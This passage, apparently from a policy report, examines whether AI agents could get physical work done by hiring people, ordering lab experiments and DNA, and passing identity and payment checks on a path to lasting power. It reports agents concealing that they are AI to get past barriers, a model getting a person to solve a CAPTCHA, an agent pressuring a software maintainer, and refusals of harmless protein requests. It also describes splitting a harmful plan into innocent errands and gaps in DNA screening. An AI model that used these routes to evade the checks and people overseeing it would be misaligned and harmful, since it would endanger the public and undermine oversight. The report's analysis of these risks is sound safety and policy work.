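RentAHuman has since moved towards ordinary business. Its website now invites people to plan sign campaigns and test designs, and agents are one of several kinds of customer. According to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company also collects data for AI and robotics firms, including recordings of household chores for training robots. The two smaller marketplaces that YeckehZaare checked were almost empty.

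### How much of the market is abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings in their sample into six categories:

| Category | Share of the 303 listings |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 4.0% |
| Fraudulent accounts | 2.6% |
| Social media manipulation | 1.7% |
| Referral fraud | 1.7% |
| Impersonation | 1.3% |
| Getting around login checks | 0.3% |

These add up to just under 12%, but the study's test of screening rules counts 51 abusive listings, or about 17%. The largest category is the least convincing. Seven of its 12 listings came from an automated system and asked for someone to phone a public library about its opening hours. The coders also marked the Barcelona errand with the cold Pepsi as relevant to security. They reasoned that the same method could serve a hostile purpose, but that is true of almost any errand.

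Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for human customers. The share on RentAHuman in its first weeks was no higher and perhaps lower, but RentAHuman also gave software a way to post such jobs.

Seven simple rules, mostly keyword searches, flagged all 51 abusive listings and only one harmless one. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after reading the same 303 listings they tested them on, and a careful poster could choose other words. Still, the result suggests that the platform could have removed the crudest cases in February with very little effort.

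### Persuasion without pay

An agent that can persuade people to act doesn't need to hold payment for them in escrow. The evidence that language models persuade well is now strong, at least for conversations in studies. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

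The donations matter more here than the debates, because giving money away is an action that costs the donor something, while people often tell a researcher that they have changed their minds and then do nothing about it. The donations also bear on step 2 of the sufficiency argument, obtaining money, though an agent would need an account in somebody's name to receive any. A donation is still an easy request to grant, since a person can make one in a minute without getting up. Study participants have also already agreed to have the conversation, and getting that agreement is often the hardest part for a stranger writing by email.

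In AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, several language-model agents, each with its own computer, work together on a goal while the public watches. In 2025 their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and they had to find the audience themselves. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear the story. A human volunteer hosted the event because the agents could not be there.

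Twenty-three people is a respectable turnout for an unknown story, and nobody paid them to come. But the main attraction was probably that the organisers were famous for being AIs, as it is for some visitors to Andon Market. The result is weak evidence of how many people would turn up for an agent that hid that it was an AI, or that asked for several days' work instead of an evening in the park.

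The non-existent Halloween parade that Yudkowsky and Soares mention drew a much larger crowd. On 31 October 2024, people filled O'Connell Street in central Dublin until the police announced that there was no parade. A website about Halloween events had listed the parade, reportedly in a post written with the help of a language model. People ran the website, and readers found it through search engines.

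The two crowds suggest that reaching many people with a good offer can matter more than skill in persuasion. The Dublin listing advertised a free evening out in a city where a parade was believable. Deliberately deceiving people like this would be easy, but it could only get them to do what they already wanted to do.

In R v Jaswant Singh Chail, a British case that Krook discusses, a mentally ill man told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and he set out with a crossbow before the police arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Chail already had the plan when he told the chatbot about it, so the case is about a chatbot strengthening an existing intention. Agents might also coerce people. In 2026 an agent tried to pressure a software maintainer, though its aim was to get its code accepted,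 not to cause a physical effect.

### People hidden behind the software

Customers of an AI service sometimes don't know that people do part of the work. Facebook was open about using human staff to handle requests that the software behind its assistant M, which it began testing in 2015, could not. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They allege that he told investors that AI completed the app's purchases, while contractors in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

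Such arrangements are the reverse of RentAHuman, since the customer thinks a program is acting when a person is. They are a reason to be careful with any claim that an agent arranged something physical without human help. Reporters who asked about the lobster and the Budapest sign found people closely involved, and neither case was a secret.

They also show that it is easy to run a service with hidden human workers. The contractors followed instructions on a screen for customers they never met, and a shop that received one of their orders was dealing with a person. An agent could use people in the same way to pass a check designed to stop programs. GPT-4 did this on a small scale when it looked for a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

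### What a hired person can know

Someone who takes a job from a listing sees a title, a description, a price and a displayed name. The name may not identify the poster, since one account in the February sample posted under three different names. A listing in Porto offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it. Somebody did it, and Pérez Colomé found no explanation of what it was for.

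Human criminals already use workers who don't know what they are helping with. The head of TurboTenant, a property software company, told Real Estate News (2026) that fraudsters hire American freelancers to post fake rental advertisements without telling them that the job is fraud. Rental sites treat advertisements posted from abroad as suspicious, so the fraudsters need someone who is actually in the country, which intelligence alone cannot provide.

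*A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's piece in JURIST, raises the concern that a customer could divide a harmful plan into many harmless errands, each for a different worker. An agent could do this in seconds, and only the agent, and perhaps its user, would know what the errands were for.

This method suits gathering information much better than building equipment, which step 4 of the sufficiency argument requires. Software can combine the facts that workers report without anyone else needing to see the result, but parts that workers make or fetch have to come together in one place, and whoever assembles them sees much more than the other workers did.

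### Who is liable

English law already covers people who act through others. Someone who plans or encourages a crime is an accessory, and a court can punish them as if they had committed it themselves. If the person who carries out the act doesn't know what they are doing, the law treats them as an "innocent agent" and the person who directed them as the offender. For example, a man commits theft if he lies to a porter that a suitcase is his and has the porter fetch it.

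Krook explains why an AI agent does not fit. To be an accessory, someone must assist or encourage the crime and must intend to. An agent can certainly do the first, and courts set the bar low. In R v Giannetto (1997), the English Court of Appeal held that it would be enough to answer "oh goody" to a man who says he is going to kill his wife. But an agent is not a legal person, and in the law's eyes it has no mind with which to intend anything. Whether anyone is guilty then depends on the people at either end:

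| What the user wanted | What the worker knew | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A crime | Nothing | The user is guilty and the worker is an innocent agent |
| A crime | What the task was for | Both may be guilty |
| Something lawful | Nothing | Perhaps nobody is guilty |
| Something lawful | That the task was criminal | The worker is guilty |

The third row describes what Krook, following the philosopher Andreas Matthias, calls a "responsibility gap". The user did not ask for a crime, the worker was not aware of one, and the developer could not predict what the agent would do. A prosecutor might still argue that the user was reckless to give an agent a broad goal and a bank card, at least for offences where recklessness is enough to convict. That argument should get stronger as more agents misbehave in public, because users will find it harder to claim they had no warning.

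Krook adds two harder cases. In one, the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they wanted. In the other, a user who does want a crime committed instructs a team of agents, which together hire the workers. That user is clearly guilty under the law, but investigators would first have to trace the instructions through several agents.

Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be a separate offence that requires proof of intent, and developers would be liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. He considers punishing the agents themselves impractical.

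Strict liability seems right for users, who choose the agent, give it money and can set its limits. It seems harsh for workers. Someone with a €9 errand has little information and few ways to get more, so punishing them for the plan would mostly punish people for being poor enough to take odd jobs. Restricting the rule to widely known risks helps, since most people would recognise that lending their identity to a stranger is dangerous, but it doesn't address the harmless-looking errands that create the gap.

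Unpaid workers have a related difficulty in civil law, since Alvarez, for example, cannot sue Klawfman. JURIST's contributor notes that the contract must belong to the developer, the account owner or the platform, and that RentAHuman's description of agents that "hire" and "manage" people leaves unclear which. The question matters more if the worker counts as an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their work so closely, and a listing that specifies every movement controls the work even more closely. But courts in Amsterdam and Paris have since ruled for Uber in cases about similar drivers, so a worker could not count on winning.

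The platform may be in the best position to notice a plan divided among several workers, because it holds every listing an account has posted, while each worker sees only one. Linking these listings would be much like Ticketmaster's efforts to link orders from different customers, and a customer could evade this in the same way, by using many accounts. On RentAHuman, an agent can open an account with a name and an email address.

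## Ordering laboratory work, chemicals, DNA and manufactured parts

Almost anybody could photograph a building or hold up a sign for an agent. An agent seeking lasting power, as step 4 of the sufficiency argument requires, would also need equipment that nobody stocks and would have to have it made. Many businesses make products such as machine parts, circuit boards and strands of DNA to order for customers they never meet, and some will run a customer's experiments.

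Three claims about these businesses are easily confused: that an agent can order their routine products, that it can plan experiments for a distant laboratory to run, and that it can have something new and dangerous made. The most alarming version of the sufficiency argument depends on the third, which is much stronger than the other two.

### How a remote order reaches a workshop or laboratory

A customer who wants a metal bracket uploads a design file. The manufacturer's software measures the part, flags features the machines cannot produce, such as a wall that is too thin, and quotes a price. A machine then cuts the bracket from a solid block, or a 3D printer builds it up in layers. Ordering a circuit board works in much the same way, except that the files show copper tracks and holes. Staff tend to get involved when a design is unusual or the software cannot price it.

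Chemical suppliers mostly sell products from a catalogue, and many sell only to companies and institutions that have opened an account. A DNA synthesis firm receives a sequence as text, builds the molecule and ships it. Customers of a cloud laboratory order and monitor experiments remotely. Robots do most of the handling, and staff load the materials.

| Service | What the customer sends | What software or staff mainly check |
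|---|---|---|
| Printed or machined parts | A drawing | Whether the machines can make the shape |
| Circuit boards | Layout files | Whether the tracks and holes are within the factory's limits |
| Chemicals | An order from a catalogue | Who the buyer is and whether the law restricts the substance |
| Synthetic DNA | A sequence | Whether the firm can make it and, at firms that screen, whether it is dangerous and who wants it |
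| Cloud laboratory | Instructions for an experiment | Whether the instruments and materials can carry it out |

Most of these checks are about whether the business can do the job. Software can prepare all the files, so an agent with an account and a payment card should be able to order a bracket fairly easily. It is harder to find out whether the bracket is any good. Somebody has to fit it and try it, because a part that matches its drawing exactly may still bend under load.

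A factory can make a bracket in a new shape with the machines and methods it already uses. An agent that needs a new method, or a device that nobody knows how to build, has to run experiments. Cloud laboratories are therefore the best test of what an agent can achieve, and researchers began connecting language models to them in 2023.

### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Coscientist was an agent that chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built around GPT-4. It could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and send instructions to laboratory machines. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of Coscientist on six kinds of task, one of which used a commercial cloud laboratory. Coscientist read the laboratory's documentation and wrote a short program requesting a standard analysis of a caffeine sample. The program ran,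 and the laboratory's software chose the settings Coscientist had left out. But the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample, and Boiko and colleagues concluded that cloud laboratories need automatic quality control.

For its most ambitious task, Coscientist used a small liquid-handling robot. It looked up two well-known chemical reactions online, chose suitable ingredients from those on the robot's plate and wrote the robot's program. When it got a command for the heater wrong, it consulted the manual and fixed the command. Both reactions produced the intended substance. People moved the plates between machines by hand but made no decisions about the chemistry.

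ChemCrow used GPT-4 and 18 chemistry tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), it planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, then carried out the plans on a robotic platform that IBM Research operated remotely. All four syntheses worked. The platform often rejects computer-written procedures for practical reasons, such as too little solvent, and a chemist usually has to repair them. ChemCrow instead used the error reports to revise its procedures until the robots could run them.

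All four substances were already known, and Bran and colleagues say anyone with access to the same tools would probably have got the same result. They also say human operators and chemists closely review and control the work on any automated chemistry platform. The demonstration is good evidence that a 2023 model could operate a remote laboratory, but it does not show that the model could invent anything.

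Expert chemists mostly preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 working without tools, especially on hard problems. A language model that graded the same answers preferred GPT-4's because they were fluent and looked complete. An agent that judged its own designs by how convincing they sounded would have the same weakness, so it would need laboratory results to find out which ones were wrong.

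### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory in Boston

The largest public demonstration began in 2025, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. They had it work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. Scientists mix DNA that encodes the protein with an extract from broken-up cells, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The ingredients affect each other in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a cheap recipe takes many attempts.

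*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes using GPT-5 to find a way to make a protein that glows green at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 wrote recipes in batches, and robots mixed each recipe in tiny wells on a plastic plate, measured the glow and sent the results back to GPT-5 for the next batch. After six rounds, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, about 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and made 27% more protein per litre.

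The accounts disagree about how many recipes the robots tested. Smith and colleagues give 29,527 on 480 plates, though their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates. Any of these totals is far more than a person could test by hand with a pipette. According to Ginkgo Bioworks, the preprint had not been peer reviewed when the companies announced it.

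Before the robots started, software checked every plate's layout, control samples, volumes and ingredients to prevent GPT-5 from requesting something the machines could not do. The check missed at least one kind of error. After the team offered GPT-5 more ingredients, it tried to fit in so many that it specified a negative amount of water. Technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway with a slightly larger volume, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Staff whose job is to help a customer's experiment succeed can be expected to fix such errors. This kind of human review makes an agent more capable, but it works as a safeguard only if the reviewers also look for danger.

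People did much more than load the machines. When GPT-5 in its notes criticised the variation between repeated measurements, the scientists reformulated some of the stock solutions. They bought the extra ingredients it suggested if they were for sale, but most of the enzymes were not. Halfway through, they also improved the DNA and the cell extract. The record came from small tubes that people tested by hand. On the robots' plates, the record recipe made 0.29 grams of protein per litre, against roughly 0.25 for the published recipe. Another of GPT-5's recipes, at $430 per gram, made 0.72 grams per litre.

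Cost and yield both improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access and a computer for analysing data. But in that round the team also gave it the rival recipe and more detailed measurements, and started using the better DNA and extract. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from internet access.

The experiment does help to show what slows such work down. GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the results and propose new experiments, while the six rounds took six months, so even instant analysis would have saved almost no time. The mixtures needed about 20 hours to react, and much of the remaining time presumably went on supplies, machine time and the improvements people were making. This fits the sceptics' view that physical work limits the speed. But the laboratory tried almost 5,000 recipes in an average round, so an agent with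 access to robots can learn a lot from each one.

OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work needed experienced people. Since 2 March 2026, outside researchers have been able to submit experiments to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory for as little as $39 a run, according to Scientific American. An agent acting for an account holder could afford many runs.

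### Designing DNA for a benchtop machine

A benchtop synthesiser makes short strands of DNA in the user's own laboratory. *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes a test of whether language-model agents could design DNA for such a machine. The researchers built agents from eight models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and connected them to a simulated version of the machine's controls. Each agent had to design short strands that would join into a longer piece, either the gene for a harmless glowing protein or a segment of a virus's genetic material.

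All eight models produced sensible designs in at least some attempts, but the older ones regularly missed a step needed for the strands to join. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a researcher's summary of the report, says that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review.

The RAND team also had one design for the glowing protein made and put into bacteria, and the bacteria glowed green under ultraviolet light. People did the laboratory work, and the agent's instructions for it needed only minor changes. The design came from OpenAI's o3, one of the models that usually missed the joining step, so it was presumably among o3's better attempts. Biologists have used the protein as a marker for decades. The test shows that an agent can turn a known gene into a usable order, which is hard for a beginner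 but routine for a molecular biologist.

Four of the models refused every request that involved the virus. Two of them, o3 and Claude Opus 4, also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. RAND's researchers warn against treating the refusals as effective protection, because they did not seriously try to bypass them.

### The trial with 153 beginners

The agents in these demonstrations worked with skilled staff or good robots. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, studied people with almost no laboratory experience. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

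For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together modeled the laboratory work involved in making a virus, from measuring tiny volumes of liquid to growing cells. They had safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The main measure was how many finished the three central tasks.

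Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily have produced this difference. But with so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The results are compatible with language models cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between. If 6% of beginners succeed unaided, a trial would need roughly 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

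Other measurements suggest a small benefit. The group with language models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. A later statistical analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that success was about 1.4 times as likely with a language model, but the results were also consistent with no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

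The trial tests whether a chatbot can make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill, the tacit knowledge that sceptics stress. It is therefore good evidence about a scheme in which an agent sends materials to an untrained helper, as in Yudkowsky's synthesis scenario, although that scenario assumes a far better designer. It provides much less evidence about an agent that sends its instructions to a professional laboratory, where the staff already have the practical skills.

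The models' age matters more for some failures than for others. In one of the central tasks, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them made their first requests sooner than those who didn't, but asked for the right things about as often. Newer models would probably do better on this task, since RAND found the clearest improvement in design. Better designs would not improve a beginner's manual skills, but a newer model might give better advice about what went wrong. Hong and colleagues say tests like theirs will have to continue as models and users improve.

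### Where the evidence stops

The evidence supports the two weaker of the three claims well. Fixed-rule bots could already order stocked goods, and Luna has since commissioned ordinary painting work. Coscientist, ChemCrow and GPT-5 all used software to have experiments run, and by 2026 a model could direct a long series of experiments. In each case a principal supplied the account, the money, the laboratory and the goal.

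The claim is about something both new and dangerous. GPT-5 met the novelty requirement to a degree, since OpenAI says that nobody had previously tested some of its successful recipes in that form. But the search was unusually well suited to a machine. Every ingredient was in stock or could be bought, the same robots took the same time to test every recipe, and every result was a number, because brighter wells contained more protein. An agent inventing a self-copying machine would have no working version to improve, so most of its early attempts might score zero and it would learn very little from them.

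Nobody has publicly shown an agent having something dangerous made, and responsible researchers would not try. They use harmless substitutes and stop before the final step. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a harmless product. Refusals like those in RAND's test can also make it unclear what a model is able to do. In a separate RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that seven agents could choose specialised biological software and begin to use it. They called for targeted tests of whether agents can design things with such software. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI developers set up, expects agents to increasingly coordinate these tools with laboratory automation, which could make dangerous abilities more accessible (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*,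 issue brief, 2026).

### What DNA suppliers check

DNA synthesis has the most developed checks of any of these services. In sequence screening, the supplier compares an order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In customer screening, it checks who is buying and whether they have a legitimate reason. Both are necessary because a sequence that is harmless in a vaccine laboratory may be alarming in a private flat.

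Checking DNA orders makes more sense than checking orders for most other supplies, because a DNA order contains the design of the DNA, while a pipette order gives no indication of how the pipette will be used. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt the making of a biological weapon, and found synthetic DNA the most promising. Gene-length DNA is difficult to make well, so only about 200 firms supply the world, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

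Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders themselves, mostly by choice. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, have done so voluntarily for more than a decade. According to IFP, several studies with test orders have found screening across the industry inadequate, though experts have disputed the methods of one. IFP also says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, which helps explain why some firms see little reason to spend money on screening.

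Most of the cost of screening DNA orders comes from checking customers, which involves looking up their employer, their publications and any sanctions against them. Language models can do much of this. In *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), Acelas and colleagues tried five models on 41 customer profiles. The best passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for human screeners, and the cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18. They want a person to keep the final decision on whether to ship. If firms adopt such tools, language models may screen DNA orders that AI agents place.

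Experts disagree about whether screening DNA orders helps if some firms do not screen. *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the whole system. IFP replies that partial screening still helps, because it also deters people and leaves records for investigators. It compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did.

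The comparison is only partly reassuring, because police can tolerate some car thefts, while one successful biological attack could be a catastrophe. IFP's model also implies that screening by 10% or 20% of firms provides almost no deterrence, and that the benefits grow quickly only once more than half of firms screen. IFP therefore aims for at least 80%.

Fear of arrest can deter a person who runs an agent, but not an agent acting on its own. Record-keeping may matter more in that case, because a supplier's report of a suspicious order can serve as a warning even when the attempt fails, provided that somebody acts on it.

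### The law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In 2010 the US government published voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers on screening orders, which it updated in 2023. An executive order from President Biden then made screening a condition of federal funding, so scientists with government grants would have had to buy from firms that screen. The Trump administration withdrew this requirement in mid-2025 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

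A new US federal policy on DNA screening again covers only publicly funded research, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Until now, firms have checked orders for sequences that resemble one on a government list. From 13 October 2026 they must also catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

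A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would go further. It would require every synthesis firm that sells to American customers to screen, and would add audits and test orders, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The burden would fall on synthesis firms and not on AI developers, as ChinaTalk notes, which made the proposal easy for the AI companies' heads to support but does not make it wrong.

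Britain and the European Union have moved towards requiring firms to screen DNA orders. The British government made mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy. An analysis cited by IFP estimates that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 it spent on compulsory screening, mostly by reducing the risk of a pandemic. The EU's Biotech Act is largely about removing regulations, but it includes screening as a core security measure. IFP wrote in June 2026 that no mandate had taken effect and that responsible suppliers were still asking governments to hold all suppliers to the same rules.

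One country's rules can influence suppliers elsewhere. IFP spoke to a German firm that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market-access rules may spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without an international agreement. The effect will be weaker on suppliers with few American customers, and about a third of the world's DNA synthesis firms are in China. ChinaTalk therefore wants screening on the agenda when the United States and China discuss AI.

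## Identity checks, payment checks and delivery

Step 3 of the sufficiency argument is that nobody along the way recognises and stops the agent's order. Most sellers learn less about an order's purpose than a DNA supplier does, so whether this step holds depends mainly on general checks. Businesses and governments designed these checks to prevent fraud, money laundering and under-age sales, long before AI agents could place orders.

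A check can establish who is ordering, whether the order is allowed, or whether the customer is human. The table lists the main checks in roughly the order a customer meets them.

| Check | What it establishes | Who usually bears the loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA or bot blocking | Whether the customer is human | The site, and customers who miss out on scarce goods |
| Opening an account | Who is ordering, but only loosely | The platform and the people who trade on it |
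| Bank identity rules | Who is ordering, in the sense of who owns the money | Victims of any fraud, and the bank if a regulator fines it |
| Card authentication | Who is ordering: whether the cardholder approves the payment | The shop, or the card's issuer if it had authenticated the cardholder |
| Age or licence check | Whether the order is allowed | Whoever the goods harm, and the seller if it loses its licence |
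| Signature | Who is ordering: whom the contract binds | The other party, if the signatory had no authority |
| Delivery | Whether somebody can take the goods in | Usually the seller, until the goods arrive |

### From the website to the front door

A site can block bots with CAPTCHAs and with background software that looks for signs of automation, such as impossibly fast clicks. Neither method identifies the visitor, so they can let through a thief with a stolen card and block an honest customer's agent.

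These checks have become less reliable. Search Engine Journal notes that when an AI browser visits a website for its user, the traffic often looks the same as an ordinary visit. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a 2026 RAND report by Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, found that software barriers meant to keep AI agents out did not work against current agents, largely because several leading models concealed or misstated their identity as AI systems.

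Stricter blocking can also turn away more human customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 2,000 visitors to a shop is an agent, and that the shop's software blocks 95% of agents and mistakenly blocks 1% of people. Out of a million visitors, it would block 475 agents and 9,995 people, so about 95% of the visitors it turned away would be human. A shop might therefore tolerate some agents while they are rare.

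To open an account, a customer usually has to provide an email address, sometimes a phone number, and accept the site's terms. This shows that somebody controls the address, but not who. RentAHuman requires little more than this from agents, and ticket brokers allegedly used thousands of accounts. An account is more useful to the seller after it is opened, because it links the orders made through it and the seller can close it.

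An American bank must obtain a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to be reasonably sure who the customer is. A company can also open an account, but the bank must identify its main owners and at least one person who controls it. An AI agent has no date of birth, and if it acted through a company, the bank would still look for people who own or control the company.

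Cryptocurrency is the main exception, because people can create a wallet without identifying themselves. An agent with its own wallet could therefore pay sellers who accept cryptocurrency without going through a bank's checks. But most shops and landlords want ordinary money, and the regulated exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money do identify their customers.

Card authentication is a separate check on each payment. The European Union requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments, and Britain has kept similar rules. The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only they know (such as a password), something only they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval must also apply to a specific amount and payee, so a change to either requires a new approval.

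This works well when an agent finds the book and its user approves the payment on their phone, but badly when the user wants the agent to buy without asking. Nobody is there to touch the fingerprint sensor, and the user can't approve a payee the agent has not yet chosen. The rules have exceptions, such as small payments and later payments in a series the customer has already authorised, but legislators did not write these exceptions for software that picks its own shops.

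It is unclear who should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase may well count as authorised if the cardholder gave the agent the card, even if they would never have approved that order.

Of the checks in the table, only age and licence checks depend on what is being bought. An American who buys a gun from an online dealer normally has to collect it in person from a licensed dealer, who arranges a background check. In Britain, a courier who delivers a kitchen knife to someone's home has to hand it to an adult. The courier checks whoever opens the door, who may know nothing about the order. Chemical and DNA suppliers check their customers for similar reasons, although the law does not always require it. Most goods, including nearly everything Andon's agents bought, need no such check.

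Since 2000, American federal law has recognised contracts that a program helped to form, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. A program can click "accept", but the contract must bind a person or company, which is why Andon signed the lease for its shop. Some documents have further requirements. In England, for example, a deed needs a witness who is physically present at the signing.

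Delivery requires an address and someone to take the goods in. For most parcels, the courier confirms only that the package arrived, and may leave it on the step. A driver delivering a lorry-load of steel, however, needs someone to open a gate, unload the steel and sign for it. Delivery is therefore a weak check on small goods but a much stronger one on the heavy equipment that an independent agent would need.

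### Consent that the user gives in advance

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the secure-login standards body FIDO Alliance, writes that today's payment infrastructure "assumes a human is present at checkout" and offers little support for authority that a person has delegated to software. Several companies have tried to fill this gap, and their schemes differ mainly in what they prove about the user's consent.

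Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, has the most fully documented approach. It records consent in "mandates", digital documents that show who signed them and whether anyone has altered them since. One mandate covers what the agent may buy and the other covers how it may pay. According to the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase of walking boots while the user is at work would go like this:

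1. The agent draws up the conditions, for example one pair in size 42 for no more than £120.
2. The user reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model involved, and signs them. The signed conditions name the agent's cryptographic key, so that only this agent can use them.
3. The agent finds boots for £110. The shop sends a signed description of the order, and the agent signs a mandate for exactly that order.
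4. The shop's software checks that the order meets the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment.

If the boots cost £130, the check fails and the shop must reject the order. A user who is present can instead sign the final order.

The AP2 specification treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. As with a network sandbox, the limit on payments should hold whatever the model decides to do. The signed documents can also serve as evidence in a dispute, though AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve it.

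An AP2 mandate proves that the user agreed to certain conditions, and narrower conditions give more protection. It does not show what the goods are for, so a mandate to spend £120 on glassware would look the same whether the user planned to make jam or explosives. AP2 also does not prove which agent is calling. According to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide by the payment company Eco, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does that by attaching a signed identity to the agent's web requests.

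Visa began testing payments by AI agents with real invoices in October 2026. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes how an agent registered with Visa pays bills on suppliers' websites for business customers. The supplier's site recognises the agent, and the payment has to match the instruction the buyer approved for that invoice. The companies say this recognition can replace a CAPTCHA. The site doesn't need to check whether a visitor is human if it can identify the agent and the customer it is acting for.

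Mastercard combines the two kinds of proof. Its Agent Pay system replaces the card number with a substitute number called a token and confirms that the buyer authorised the agent. A companion system, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records what the buyer agreed to. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that in November an agent used both systems to buy one cup of coffee on instructions the customer had given beforehand. In a separate Mastercard product for businesses, a company issues credentials to its own agents and sets what they may buy and how much they may spend. Mastercard enforces those limits when the agent pays, and the seller can see which business the agent represents.

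In the protocol that OpenAI and Stripe published in 2025, the user confirms a purchase inside ChatGPT, and the shop receives a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. In the original version, the shop received no document signed by the user and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the user had agreed.

| Scheme | What ties the order to a consenting person | Use in late 2026 |
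|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The user's signature on the order, or on conditions that the order must meet | Mainly a specification, which FIDO working groups are developing |
| Visa | The agent's registered identity, and limits that match the buyer's instruction | Live pilot with invoices, and wider tests |
| Mastercard | A token for an authorised agent, and a record of what the buyer agreed to | Live in Shopify's Shop Pay and in small trials |
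| OpenAI and Stripe | The user's confirmation in ChatGPT, and a token for one shop and amount | Launched in 2025, but OpenAI has moved towards checkouts that shops control |

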